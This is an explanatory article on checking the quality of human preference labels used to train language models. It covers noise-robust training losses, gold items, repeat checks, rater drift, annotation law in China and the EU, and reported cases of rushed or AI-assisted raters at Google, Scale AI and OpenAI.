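When a pair has a lead of 3 and $\eta$ is 25%, a reversed label lowers the lead with a strength of 0.08 instead of 0.95, and a correct label raises it with a strength of 0.03 instead of 0.05. Three correct labels are then enough to outweigh a reversed one, instead of about twenty, so the lead keeps growing.

The win rates below compare the corrections in the experiments with deliberately reversed labels. Each is an average over two datasets and three levels of added error.

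| Loss | Reward model, Llama | Reward model, Qwen | DPO, Llama | DPO, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5% | 63.9% | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Label smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| rDPO, or its reward-model version | 75.7% | 65.9% | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 79.4% | 70.1% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Label smoothing barely helped. The large gains for DPO may not come only from correcting errors. IPO, a variant that trains the preferred response's lead over the rejected one towards a fixed size, averaged 81.8% with Llama and 72.0% with Qwen without estimating the error rate. Ordinary DPO seems to suffer partly because it pushes these leads too far, whether or not the labels are correct. The added errors were also uniformly random, which is the case the corrections were designed for.

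The claim that an upper limit is enough also assumes that every pair has a winner all careful raters would choose. If raters sincerely split 70 to 30, the loss with $\eta$ at 25% turns this into 90 to 10. With $\eta$ at 40%, it pushes the majority preference towards certainty. A cautiously high guess about the error rate thus erases real disagreement, and the developer can't detect this from the labels.

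Datasets with several labels per pair make it possible to combine both approaches. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO). It estimates each rater's reliability by the Dawid-Skene method, drops pairs it estimates to be ties, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, since an evenly split pair still counts for 57% as much as a unanimous one.

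They tested it on MultiPref, with 227 identified raters, and on HelpSteer2. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons with ordinary training, but only 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 were with SimPO, a DPO variant that did very badly on HelpSteer2 without help. For DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results on Arena-Hard were:

| Training data | Before training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with RGPO |
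|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |

On MultiPref, unadjusted feedback provided most of the improvement, which is evidence against the need to adjust for differences between raters. On HelpSteer2, training on adjusted feedback only brought the model back to about where it started. This is weak evidence that adjustment isn't enough to ensure improvement, though the model had already been through its developer's preference training and may have had less to gain.

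It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from knowing the raters. RGPO raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so part of its effect is to discard doubtful pairs. Dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about gave about half the gain on Arena-Hard. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in, but one position may combine the work of several people. On MultiPref, raters who had labelled only a few pairs got very low reliability scores because there was too little data to judge them.

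### When the difference is one of values

RGPO and *Diverging Preferences* use the same two datasets but interpret disagreement between raters differently. Huang and colleagues consider a rater who often departs from the consensus less reliable, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues think she may just prefer short answers.

Treating disagreement with the consensus as error can discard a rater's votes entirely, even if she is perfectly consistent. Suppose 70% of raters prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones, and that this preference decides their votes on half of all pairs, while everyone agrees on the other half. A rater who prefers brevity then disagrees with the consensus on exactly half the pairs. A method that estimates one error rate per rater gives her votes zero weight, even on the pairs where everyone agrees.

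In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing a single winner also discards valid answers. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers won majority approval.

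The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted 65% at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the rejected winners made sense from a local or cultural perspective. An ordinary reward model also gives the second-best answer a lower score, perhaps only slightly lower, rather than deleting it.

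The case for preserving disagreement doesn't depend on that percentage. A developer who keeps each rater's labels can train a separate reward model for each group, or one that predicts the distribution of opinions. A distribution shows that an answer is divisive, but the developer needs a model of groups or individuals to know who would dislike it and serve them differently. Either approach is worthwhile only if the differences between raters are stable, because otherwise the model will learn to reproduce careless labeling.

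The main objection is that a deployed model still has to give one answer. Suppose the 70% who like detail would rate a long answer 9 out of 10 and the others would rate it 2, while everyone would rate a medium answer 6. The long answer has the higher average, 6.9 against 6, and would win a majority vote. The medium answer would win under a rule that protects the worst-served group. A developer who knows the full distribution of ratings still has to choose between these rules. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention others that developers use, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should refuse, or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

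When raters disagree about length, the model can often ask users what they want or learn it from their earlier requests. Users' preferences can't settle how to handle a dangerous request, because the people the answer would harm are not the ones asking. The developer has to choose a rule for such requests and take responsibility for it. Keeping each rater's labels separate at least lets the developer see how many raters the rule overrides.

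## Checking quality while the labels are being collected

Raters who have passed a calibration session can still get tired, forget a rule or pick up shortcuts, so a project also needs checks that run while they work. Suppose the shop has forty raters who each label 1,000 pairs a week. It could use the six checks below, and it needs a written rule for what happens when a check fails.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
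|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Carelessness, misread rules | Mistakes on close pairs, wrong reference answers | Preparing the items, and one label each |
| Hidden repeats | Random clicking, tiredness | Mistakes a rater makes consistently | One extra label each |
| Items rated twice | Raters who read a rule differently | Mistakes both raters make | One extra label each |
| Blind expert re-rating | The overall error rate, shared mistakes | Mistakes the expert also makes | Expert time |
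| Counts of position and length | Shortcuts | Any habit nobody thought to count | Almost nothing |
| Time per item | Labels too quick for the rater to have read both answers | Slow inattention | Almost nothing |

Whether good labels then improve the model is a separate question, which takes tests on the trained model.

### Gold items

A gold item is a pair of answers where the developer has decided in advance which one is better. The developer mixes gold items into the raters' ordinary work without marking them. For example, the shop might pair an answer that blames the customer for a late parcel with one that politely gives the new delivery date.

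Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold item needs a certain answer and should look like any other item. One unsuitable example they give is the prompt "What is the history of the bed?" with two long, reasonable answers. To find better candidates cheaply, they ranked pairs by how confident a reward model was about the winner. On most of six datasets, the most confident tenth of its predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time. They suggest that experts then filter the candidates, which is important because a reward model that has learned to favour length may be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer.

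They tested gold items on 90 people from Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person picked the safer answer in nine pairs, including two gold items, and could earn a bonus by getting both right. Half the participants saw gold items that looked like ordinary pairs. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

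| Accuracy on the other seven pairs | Both gold items right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Gold items with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both versions separated stronger raters from weaker ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking items separate them better, but with 45 people per version and seven pairs per person, the difference could easily be chance. Those seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that gold items predict accuracy on close pairs.

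*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used pairs of identical answers as catch items. These pairs are even easier to make, and in preference work the right label for them is a tie. But any attentive rater will recognise them as a test.

A gold item takes as long to label as an ordinary pair and adds nothing to the training data. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels. The rule comes from tasks such as guessing a product's price, and would give about 32 gold items for each of the shop's raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens, up to a hundred. The right number depends on how small a decline the shop wants to detect.

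### What a small weekly sample can detect

Suppose a rater normally gets 85% of gold items right. Her score on $n$ items varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{n}}$$

With 100 items, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so an alarm set two standard errors below her normal score goes off when she scores below about 78%. If her true accuracy falls to 75%, the alarm will go off a little under three-quarters of the time. With 25 items, the threshold drops to about 71%, and the alarm will go off less than a third of the time for the same fall in accuracy.

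| Gold items | Alarm line | Catches a fall to 75% | Catches a fall to 50% | False alarm at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 71% | 27% | 98% | 3% |
| 50 | 75% | 49% | over 99% | 3% |
| 100 | 78% | 71% | over 99% | 2% |
| 200 | 80% | 94% | over 99% | 2% |

A weekly sample of 25 gold items is therefore good at spotting someone who has started clicking at random, but poor at spotting someone who has become somewhat careless. Yet if her gold score reflects her ordinary work, even this smaller decline raises her error rate from 15% to 25%, and the project needs about twice as many of her labels to get the same information. The first alarm would take nearly four weeks on average, by which time she would have labelled about 3,700 pairs.

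The shop can do better at no extra cost by pooling the 100 items from the last four weeks. Testing each of the four weeks separately would catch the decline about as often (72%), but a rater who hadn't changed would have a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 2% for the pooled score. The pooled score responds slowly to a sudden collapse, so it makes sense to keep the weekly test to catch those. Forty raters will still produce about one false alarm a week, so an alarm should lead to a closer look before anyone loses work over it.

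### Repeats, second raters and experts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare hidden repeats with expert checks, using their model of a rater who attends to some items and guesses on the rest. If she attends to a share $\eta$ of items, she agrees with herself on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

of repeats, where $\delta$ allows for changes of mind even when she is paying attention. They expect $\delta$ to be small, and in that case repeats are efficient. A rater who never changes her mind when she pays attention will give the same label every time, while one who guesses on a fifth of items will contradict herself on one repeat in ten. About 30 repeats are enough to distinguish them with 95% confidence.

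The advantage disappears if attentive raters often change their minds. If they repeat 90% of their choices, the shop needs about 200 repeats to detect a rater who guesses on a fifth of items. The ten people who judged pairs twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices. If all their changes were real changes of mind, detecting the same guessing would take about 1,900 repeats, or almost two weeks' work. Some of the changes may have been careless, but ten people are too few to tell.

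Having experts re-rate each rater's work is also expensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under ideal conditions, because so many of the pairs are close. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough. They consider a few hundred checks per rater per week infeasible, and note that a company that could afford them could have the experts do the labelling instead.

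An expert who checks a random sample of 200 from the week's 40,000 labels could estimate a 15% error rate to within about five points either way, so the shop doesn't need her to grade every rater. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious labels reveals little about the others. The expert should also judge the pairs without seeing the raters' labels, which might sway her.

Having an expert re-rate a sample can also show whether the mistakes favour one kind of answer. In the earlier example, hurried raters who favoured length got 25% of labels wrong. An expert who re-rated 200 of their labels would overturn about 50, and in about 35 of those the rater had picked the longer answer. If the same number of mistakes were random, the rater would have picked the longer answer in only 12 or 13 of them, because the better answer was usually the longer one. This check works only if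 the expert doesn't favour length too.

Sending a tenth of pairs to a second rater adds a tenth to the bill and gives the shop 4,000 comparisons a week. That is enough to show which types of request raters disagree on, but not which rater is right. A related check uses the labels already collected. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. Reliability was 0.975 when the advert carried a label and 0.966 when it didn't. The averages were therefore stable, but they could be stable even if many individual labels were careless, or if most raters shared a bias, since it would appear in both halves.

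### Position, length and time

It is easy to count how often each rater chooses the first answer. If the software shuffles the order of answers, a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week and favors neither position will choose the first answer 47% to 53% of the time in nearly every week. A rater who chooses it 60% of the time favors the first position.

A preference for longer answers is harder to judge because longer answers are sometimes better, so the right standard is the rate in the expert's sample, not 50%. The hurried raters chose the longer answer in 85% of pairs, while an accurate expert would have chosen it in 75%. Comparing one rater with her colleagues would show only that she favours longer answers more than they do.

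Time per item identifies labels that raters gave too quickly. The two answers about gold and silver necklaces total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A rater who decides in 15 seconds hasn't read both answers in full, though she may still be right, since an obvious mistake in the first line can settle a comparison. A long time is little evidence of careful reading, because she may have left the task open while she was away. Time is therefore more useful as a reason to check a rater's other results than as a test of quality.

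### When a check fails

A developer should decide how to respond to a failed check before collection starts, because it will be tempting to explain the failure away when a delivery is due. The rule should specify the threshold for failure, who investigates, which labels to set aside and the conditions for using them again.

The shop could start its investigation with the gold items the rater missed. If many of her colleagues missed the same ones, the problem is probably in the items or the guideline. If only she missed them, the shop can give her more gold items, have an expert re-rate some of the items she labelled recently, and set aside everything she has labelled since her last good result. It can then keep, relabel or drop that work depending on what the expert finds.

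This can remove a substantial amount of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgements, or 16%, for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". The last reason is broad, so it is safest for the developer to define it in advance. Otherwise, it is easy to find something abnormal in labels that give an unwelcome result.

A developer can also tie raters' pay to their scores on the checks. In a model by Liu, Cai and colleagues, a rater who gets a bonus for scoring above a threshold does just enough to stay above it. Adding gold items therefore helps less than it would if the rater's effort were fixed. With $n$ gold items, the developer's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, whereas with fixed effort the uncertainty of the test would shrink exponentially. Liu,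 Wang and colleagues find that pay that rises steadily with the score does better, with a loss proportional to $1/n$. Both results are theoretical and assume that raters know the scheme and respond to it rationally.

### Finding the cause of drift

Suppose the shop's raters agree with its expert on 80% of pairs in week 1 but only 68% in week 12. The raters may have become careless, new guidelines may have confused them, or the model may have improved. Early on, many pairs contain one plainly worse answer. After several rounds of training, both answers are usually decent, so agreement falls even if the raters are as careful as before.

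As the model's answers improve, old gold items also become too easy. In week 1, a pair with one rude answer looks like ordinary work. By week 12, the model no longer writes rude answers, so the pair stands out, and a correct label on it is weak evidence of how the rater handles two polite answers. New gold items based on the model's latest answers fix this, but they are harder, so the shop can't compare scores on them with earlier scores.

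Overlapping batches make the comparison possible. In week 1, the shop sets aside a random selection of pairs that nobody has labelled. In week 12, it mixes them with new pairs. It also gives the new guidelines to a random half of the raters and lets the others keep the old ones for one more week. The expert judges each pair by the same version as the rater. The results might look like this:

| Week | Pairs | Guidelines | Agreement with the expert |
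|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | 80% |
| 12 | Old | Old | 79% |
| 12 | New | Old | 70% |
| 12 | New | New | 68% |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. The raters themselves account for one point of the fall, the closer pairs for nine and the new guidelines for two. With 400 pairs in each row, the difference between two rows is uncertain by about six points either way, so only the nine-point fall is clear. Retraining the raters would be the wrong response to that fall, because it came from the closer pairs.

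The comparison also assumes that the same people rated in both weeks. If experienced raters left in week 6, the shop should compare only the raters who worked in both. The expert should also re-rate some old pairs in case her own standard has changed.

### How gold items mislead

Gold items need an answer that is known for certain, so they tend to be clear cases. Suppose raters are right on 95% of clear pairs and 65% of close pairs, and the work contains equal numbers of both. Their overall accuracy is 80%, but they score 95% on gold items drawn from the clear pairs. If they start guessing on the close pairs, their overall accuracy falls to 72.5%, but their gold score stays at 95%.

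Raters can also learn to recognise gold items when a small pool leads to repeats, as *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns. If the shop draws 25 gold items a week from a pool of 50, a rater will have seen about half of the second week's items before, and from then on her score will partly measure her memory.

Gold items can also penalise raters for defensible judgements. Suppose ten of the 100 gold items are matters of taste, and a rater who is right on 85% of the others sincerely holds the minority view on all ten. She will be marked right on about 76 or 77 items and set off the alarm roughly six times in ten, although she is no more careless than her colleagues. Requiring several experts to agree on each gold item would prevent this but make the set easier still. The shop can also let raters contest an item with a written reason, and retire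 items that attract good objections.

### Checking ordinary users without gold items

AI companies also collect preferences from users, for example when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but the company can't insert gold items into their conversations or ask them to judge everything twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with models of unequal strength. Users who read the answers should choose the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random.

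If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer on a share $\mu$ of prompts, a user who is attentive a share $\eta$ of the time chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62% and a random clicker 50%. The method estimates each user's attentiveness in a loop much like Dawid and Skene's, using only the record of which model won. In their experiments, Cai and Li assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users. They suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert judgements.

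Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users. Each user gave 50 labels, following a reward model's preference when attentive and choosing at random otherwise. Cai and Li then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with DPO, once on all the labels and once on only those from the 80% of users whom the method rated most attentive. The win rates compare each trained version with the model before this training.

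| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All labels | Top 80% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A fifth very careless, the rest attentive | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies gradually | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | A fifth very careless, the rest attentive | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies gradually | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four cases, but training on all the labels also improved the model, which counts against the claim that quality checks are necessary. However, the carelessness was mild. The coin flips made about 9% of labels wrong in one mix of users and 12.5% in the other, well within the range where training still worked in the experiments with deliberately wrong labels.

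The method depends on a gap between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. A very large gap also has a drawback. Cai and Li cite earlier work in which pairs with one very weak answer hindered DPO.

Real users could also produce misleading results in ways that coin-flipping users can't. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look highly attentive. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plainer style will look careless, just like a rater with a minority view on gold items.

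### What the law requires

Chinese law requires parts of this routine. Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI services, applies to providers that annotate data while developing generative AI. They must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, assess annotation quality, check a sample of the annotations for accuracy, and train and supervise the annotators.

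The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in China. Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. Under Article 19, regulators can ask a provider to explain its annotation rules. Penalties come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no applicable penalty, regulators can warn the provider or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

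Article 8 sets no sample size or maximum error rate. It requires annotation rules to comply with all of the measures, which oblige providers to uphold "socialist core values", so an accurate label can include a political judgement. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a national standard from SAMR, China's market regulator, gives more detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and has chapters on annotation tools, annotation rules, and the training, assignment and management of annotators. Its GB/T number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology*. An introduction to the translation notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

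Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act has a narrower scope. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, so it would not normally cover the shop's email assistant. Providers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labelling, and must look for biases that could affect safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Their datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible". Unlike the Chinese measures, Article 10 does not specifically require providers to check a sample of labels or train annotators.

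These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Training Data*, a guide from the annotation supplier Humans in the Loop. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

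## How checks become empty under time pressure and poor incentives

A project can have the written criteria, training and sampled checks that rules like China's Article 8 require and still give raters too little time to apply the criteria, or a reason not to. Most public evidence on this comes from journalists and from contractors who rated answers for Google and OpenAI.

### Google's contracted raters

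In 2023, workers at two outside firms, Appen and Accenture, rated the answers of Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews and internal training documents. In one task, a worker received a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and a few sentences with their sources. Workers sometimes had only three minutes to respond. For some answers, the guidelines told them to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and that "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked them to judge how helpful and truthful Bard's dosage advice was for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

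At 240 words a minute, a rater needs two and a half minutes to read a 300-word answer and 300 words of source text. In a three-minute task, that leaves 30 seconds to check a dose. A rater can notice in that time whether the answer sounds confident, but can rarely find out whether it is right. The guidelines asked raters to judge accuracy but also excused them from doing so. Popular Science's article includes no reply from Google.

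Google did respond to a later complaint about raters working outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that raters at GlobalLogic, another outside firm, could at first skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, new guidance reportedly told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

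Google told Engadget that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If so, the new rule affected Google's tests of Gemini more than its training. Google's defence is partly reasonable, because a rater who knows no medicine can still tell whether an answer is readable. Google loses little if it uses the notes to keep ratings of format separate from ratings of content, but if it combines them in one score, a guess about a dose counts as much as a doctor's judgement.

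An average error rate could easily hide the problem. Suppose a rater is wrong on 15% of ordinary prompts and guesses on the remaining fifth of prompts, which require specialist knowledge she lacks. Her overall error rate is 22%, which training can tolerate if the errors are random. But her labels on the specialist prompts contain no information, and if she picks whichever answer sounds more certain instead of guessing, they may be worse than useless.

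*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, suggests that these conditions are common. The union's Alphabet branch and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 people who do data work in the United States. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report quotes raters at GlobalLogic and at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, but the survey covers many kinds of data work. The survey also records workers' opinions, collected by organisations that campaign for better conditions, so it can't provide an error rate for Google's labels.

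A right to skip prompts may not be enough, partly because of how raters are paid. Only 30% of the survey's respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available, and about two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for work. A rater may therefore earn more by guessing than by skipping a prompt and waiting unpaid for another.

### Scale AI's expert programme

Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, ran a programme for Google called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and reported by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a commentary on the leak at casilli.fr, a sociologist blames mass hiring without proper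 vetting.

Scale did have some checks. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, which Scale had left in public Google Docs, that listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". The labels show that somebody was sorting good raters from bad ones, but sorting improves the data only if the firm then removes or redoes the bad raters' work.

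Some of the spam that reached Scale may not have reached Google, because a reviewer can spot gibberish at a glance and delete it before delivery. A random preference label is harder to remove because, on its own, it looks the same as a careful one.

### Unpaid overruns

*Humans in the machine*, an October 2026 Bianet article, describes a stricter form of time pressure. Victoria (a pseudonym), a communications expert, worked as a rater on a leading AI lab's project through a firm that recruits raters. She says that soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, which she believed was meant to make workers compete for tasks.

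Paying raters only for tasks they finish within a time limit discourages care most where it is most needed. Suppose a task pays $5 and has a six-minute limit, and a careful judgement takes four minutes on a clear pair but nine on a close one. A careful rater earns nothing for the close pair, while one who guesses earns $5. The guesser's mistakes then fall mainly on close pairs, where gold items are least likely to reveal them.

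Bianet's account comes from one person and doesn't identify the lab. It is useful as a description of an incentive, but it doesn't show how many projects withhold pay this way.

### Raters who paste in AI output

A rater who is short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their ratings, and that several have been fired for doing so. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

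Two of the three worked for Mercor, the supplier whose sample guidelines rank helpfulness above accuracy. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman had also told the Wall Street Journal that contractors must install time-tracking software and that some had been caught using AI to rate AI answers.

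These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Even a count of dismissals wouldn't show that, because it would leave out people who weren't caught and include anyone dismissed by mistake.

Detection of AI-written work is also unreliable. One of the documents Cox obtained tells reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because "they are not reliable". Reviewers also can't use AI, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (such as frequent em dashes) and work finished very quickly, and they are told to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

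Honest raters can show all of these signs, so even fairly good reviewers will accuse many innocent people if cheating is rare. Suppose 5% of the raters on a 10,000-person project use AI. Reviewers catch 80% of them, or 400 people, but wrongly suspect 5% of the honest raters, or 475 people. More than half of the suspects are innocent. If reviewers wrongly suspect only 1% of honest raters, about a fifth of the suspects are innocent. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because raters who know the signs can hide them, but this makes it harder for innocent raters to defend themselves.

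Most of these signs appear only in written feedback. A rater who pastes two goldfish poems into a chatbot, asks which is better and clicks its choice leaves no suspicious wording. She may finish too quickly, but she can avoid that by waiting.

Agreement figures may not expose a rater who copies a chatbot's answers, either. Suppose careful raters each make independent mistakes on 15% of pairs. The chatbot is wrong on 25%, independently of the raters, but gives everyone who asks it the same answer. Raters who copy it will then agree with each other more often than careful raters do, despite making more mistakes.

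| Share of raters who use the chatbot | Wrong labels | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 74.5% |
| 40% | 19% | 75.2% |
| 100% | 25% | 100% |

At 40%, agreement is slightly higher than among careful raters, although the labels are worse. A chatbot that is more accurate than the raters would improve the labels, but the developer would be paying for human judgement and getting the chatbot's, including any systematic preferences it has.

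Cox also interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. The arithmetic supports that doubt if such sabotage is scattered. If 99 in 100 raters are wrong on 15% of pairs and the other always picks the worse answer, the overall error rate rises to about 15.9%, and the project needs about 5% more labels to compensate. A check may not catch a rater who does this deliberately, because someone who can reliably identify the worst answer can also pass an obvious gold item.

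### Whether any of this damaged a model

None of these accounts compares a model trained on the poor labels with one trained on better labels. Journalists can obtain guidelines, chat messages and dismissal letters, but they usually can't see which labels a developer kept or how those labels affected training. Workers with a grievance also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content.

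Cox mentions "model collapse", in which models get worse as developers train them on AI-generated text. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* correctly notes that his report doesn't prove this has happened at OpenAI. The comparison is also imperfect, because a rater who copies a chatbot's choice between two texts adds no new text for a model to imitate, though the copied label can still pass on the chatbot's preferences.

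The cases are therefore good evidence that a company can have criteria and checks without getting careful work, but weak evidence that the resulting feedback was a formality. The value of the feedback depends largely on whether time pressure only makes raters guess or pushes them all towards the same shortcut.

### When tired raters make the same mistake

Fatigue could lead raters to take such a shortcut. Comparing two answers for accuracy takes effort, while length, warmth and confidence are visible at once. Suppose the shop's raters work carefully for the first six hours of a shift and misjudge 10% of pairs. For the last two hours, they choose the longer answer, which is better in three quarters of pairs.

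| | Fresh raters | Tired raters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the longer answer is better | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong when the shorter answer is better | 10% | 100% |
| Wrong overall | 10% | 25% |
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 100% |

If raters work at the same speed all day, a quarter of the labels come from tired raters. The day's overall error rate rises only from 10% to about 14%, but on pairs where the shorter answer is better it rises to 32.5%. A reward model fitted to these labels gives an answer a score lead over the other of about 1.6 for being better and 0.9 for being longer. Agreement would be highest in the last two hours, so those hours would look like the best of the day if agreement were the only check.

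The example assumes that tired raters choose by length, which the shop would have to test. It could assign pairs to hours at random and compare how often raters pick the longer answer in the first and last hours. If each of its forty raters labels 25 pairs an hour, the shop would have 5,000 labels for each of those hours after five days. That is enough to detect a change of about two percentage points, if the labels are roughly independent.

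Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a broader way to look for such effects. They define "rater state" as a rater's condition while she works, including her mood and attention, and argue that stressful or distressing work could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. If $p_0$ is the normal probability of choosing an answer, $f$ the share of labels from raters under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain causes, the labels give

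$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and changes the probability by 15 percentage points in those cases, so the overall shift is three points. An evenly split pair becomes 53 to 47, giving the favoured answer a lead of 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training to the theoretical optimum on even this small lead would make two otherwise equally likely answers appear 77% and 23% of the time.

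The shift survives averaging even if raters make their choices independently, because the strain changes the average itself. Shared conditions add a second problem by making raters' choices correlated, so that 1,000 raters provide less information than their number suggests. For groups of $n$ raters with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide the number of raters by

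$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Both values are assumptions, and according to the paper, the correlation among RLHF raters has not been measured directly. Most of the paper's evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material, and much less comes from preference work.

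Its specific hypothesis also concerns comfort rather than length. It predicts that strained raters will favour answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and leave practical advice until later, and that models trained on their labels will do this mainly when users are distressed. The proposed audit asks a model 200 questions, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety requests. It collects at least five answers to each question and measures features such as how early validation appears and how often it outnumbers advice.

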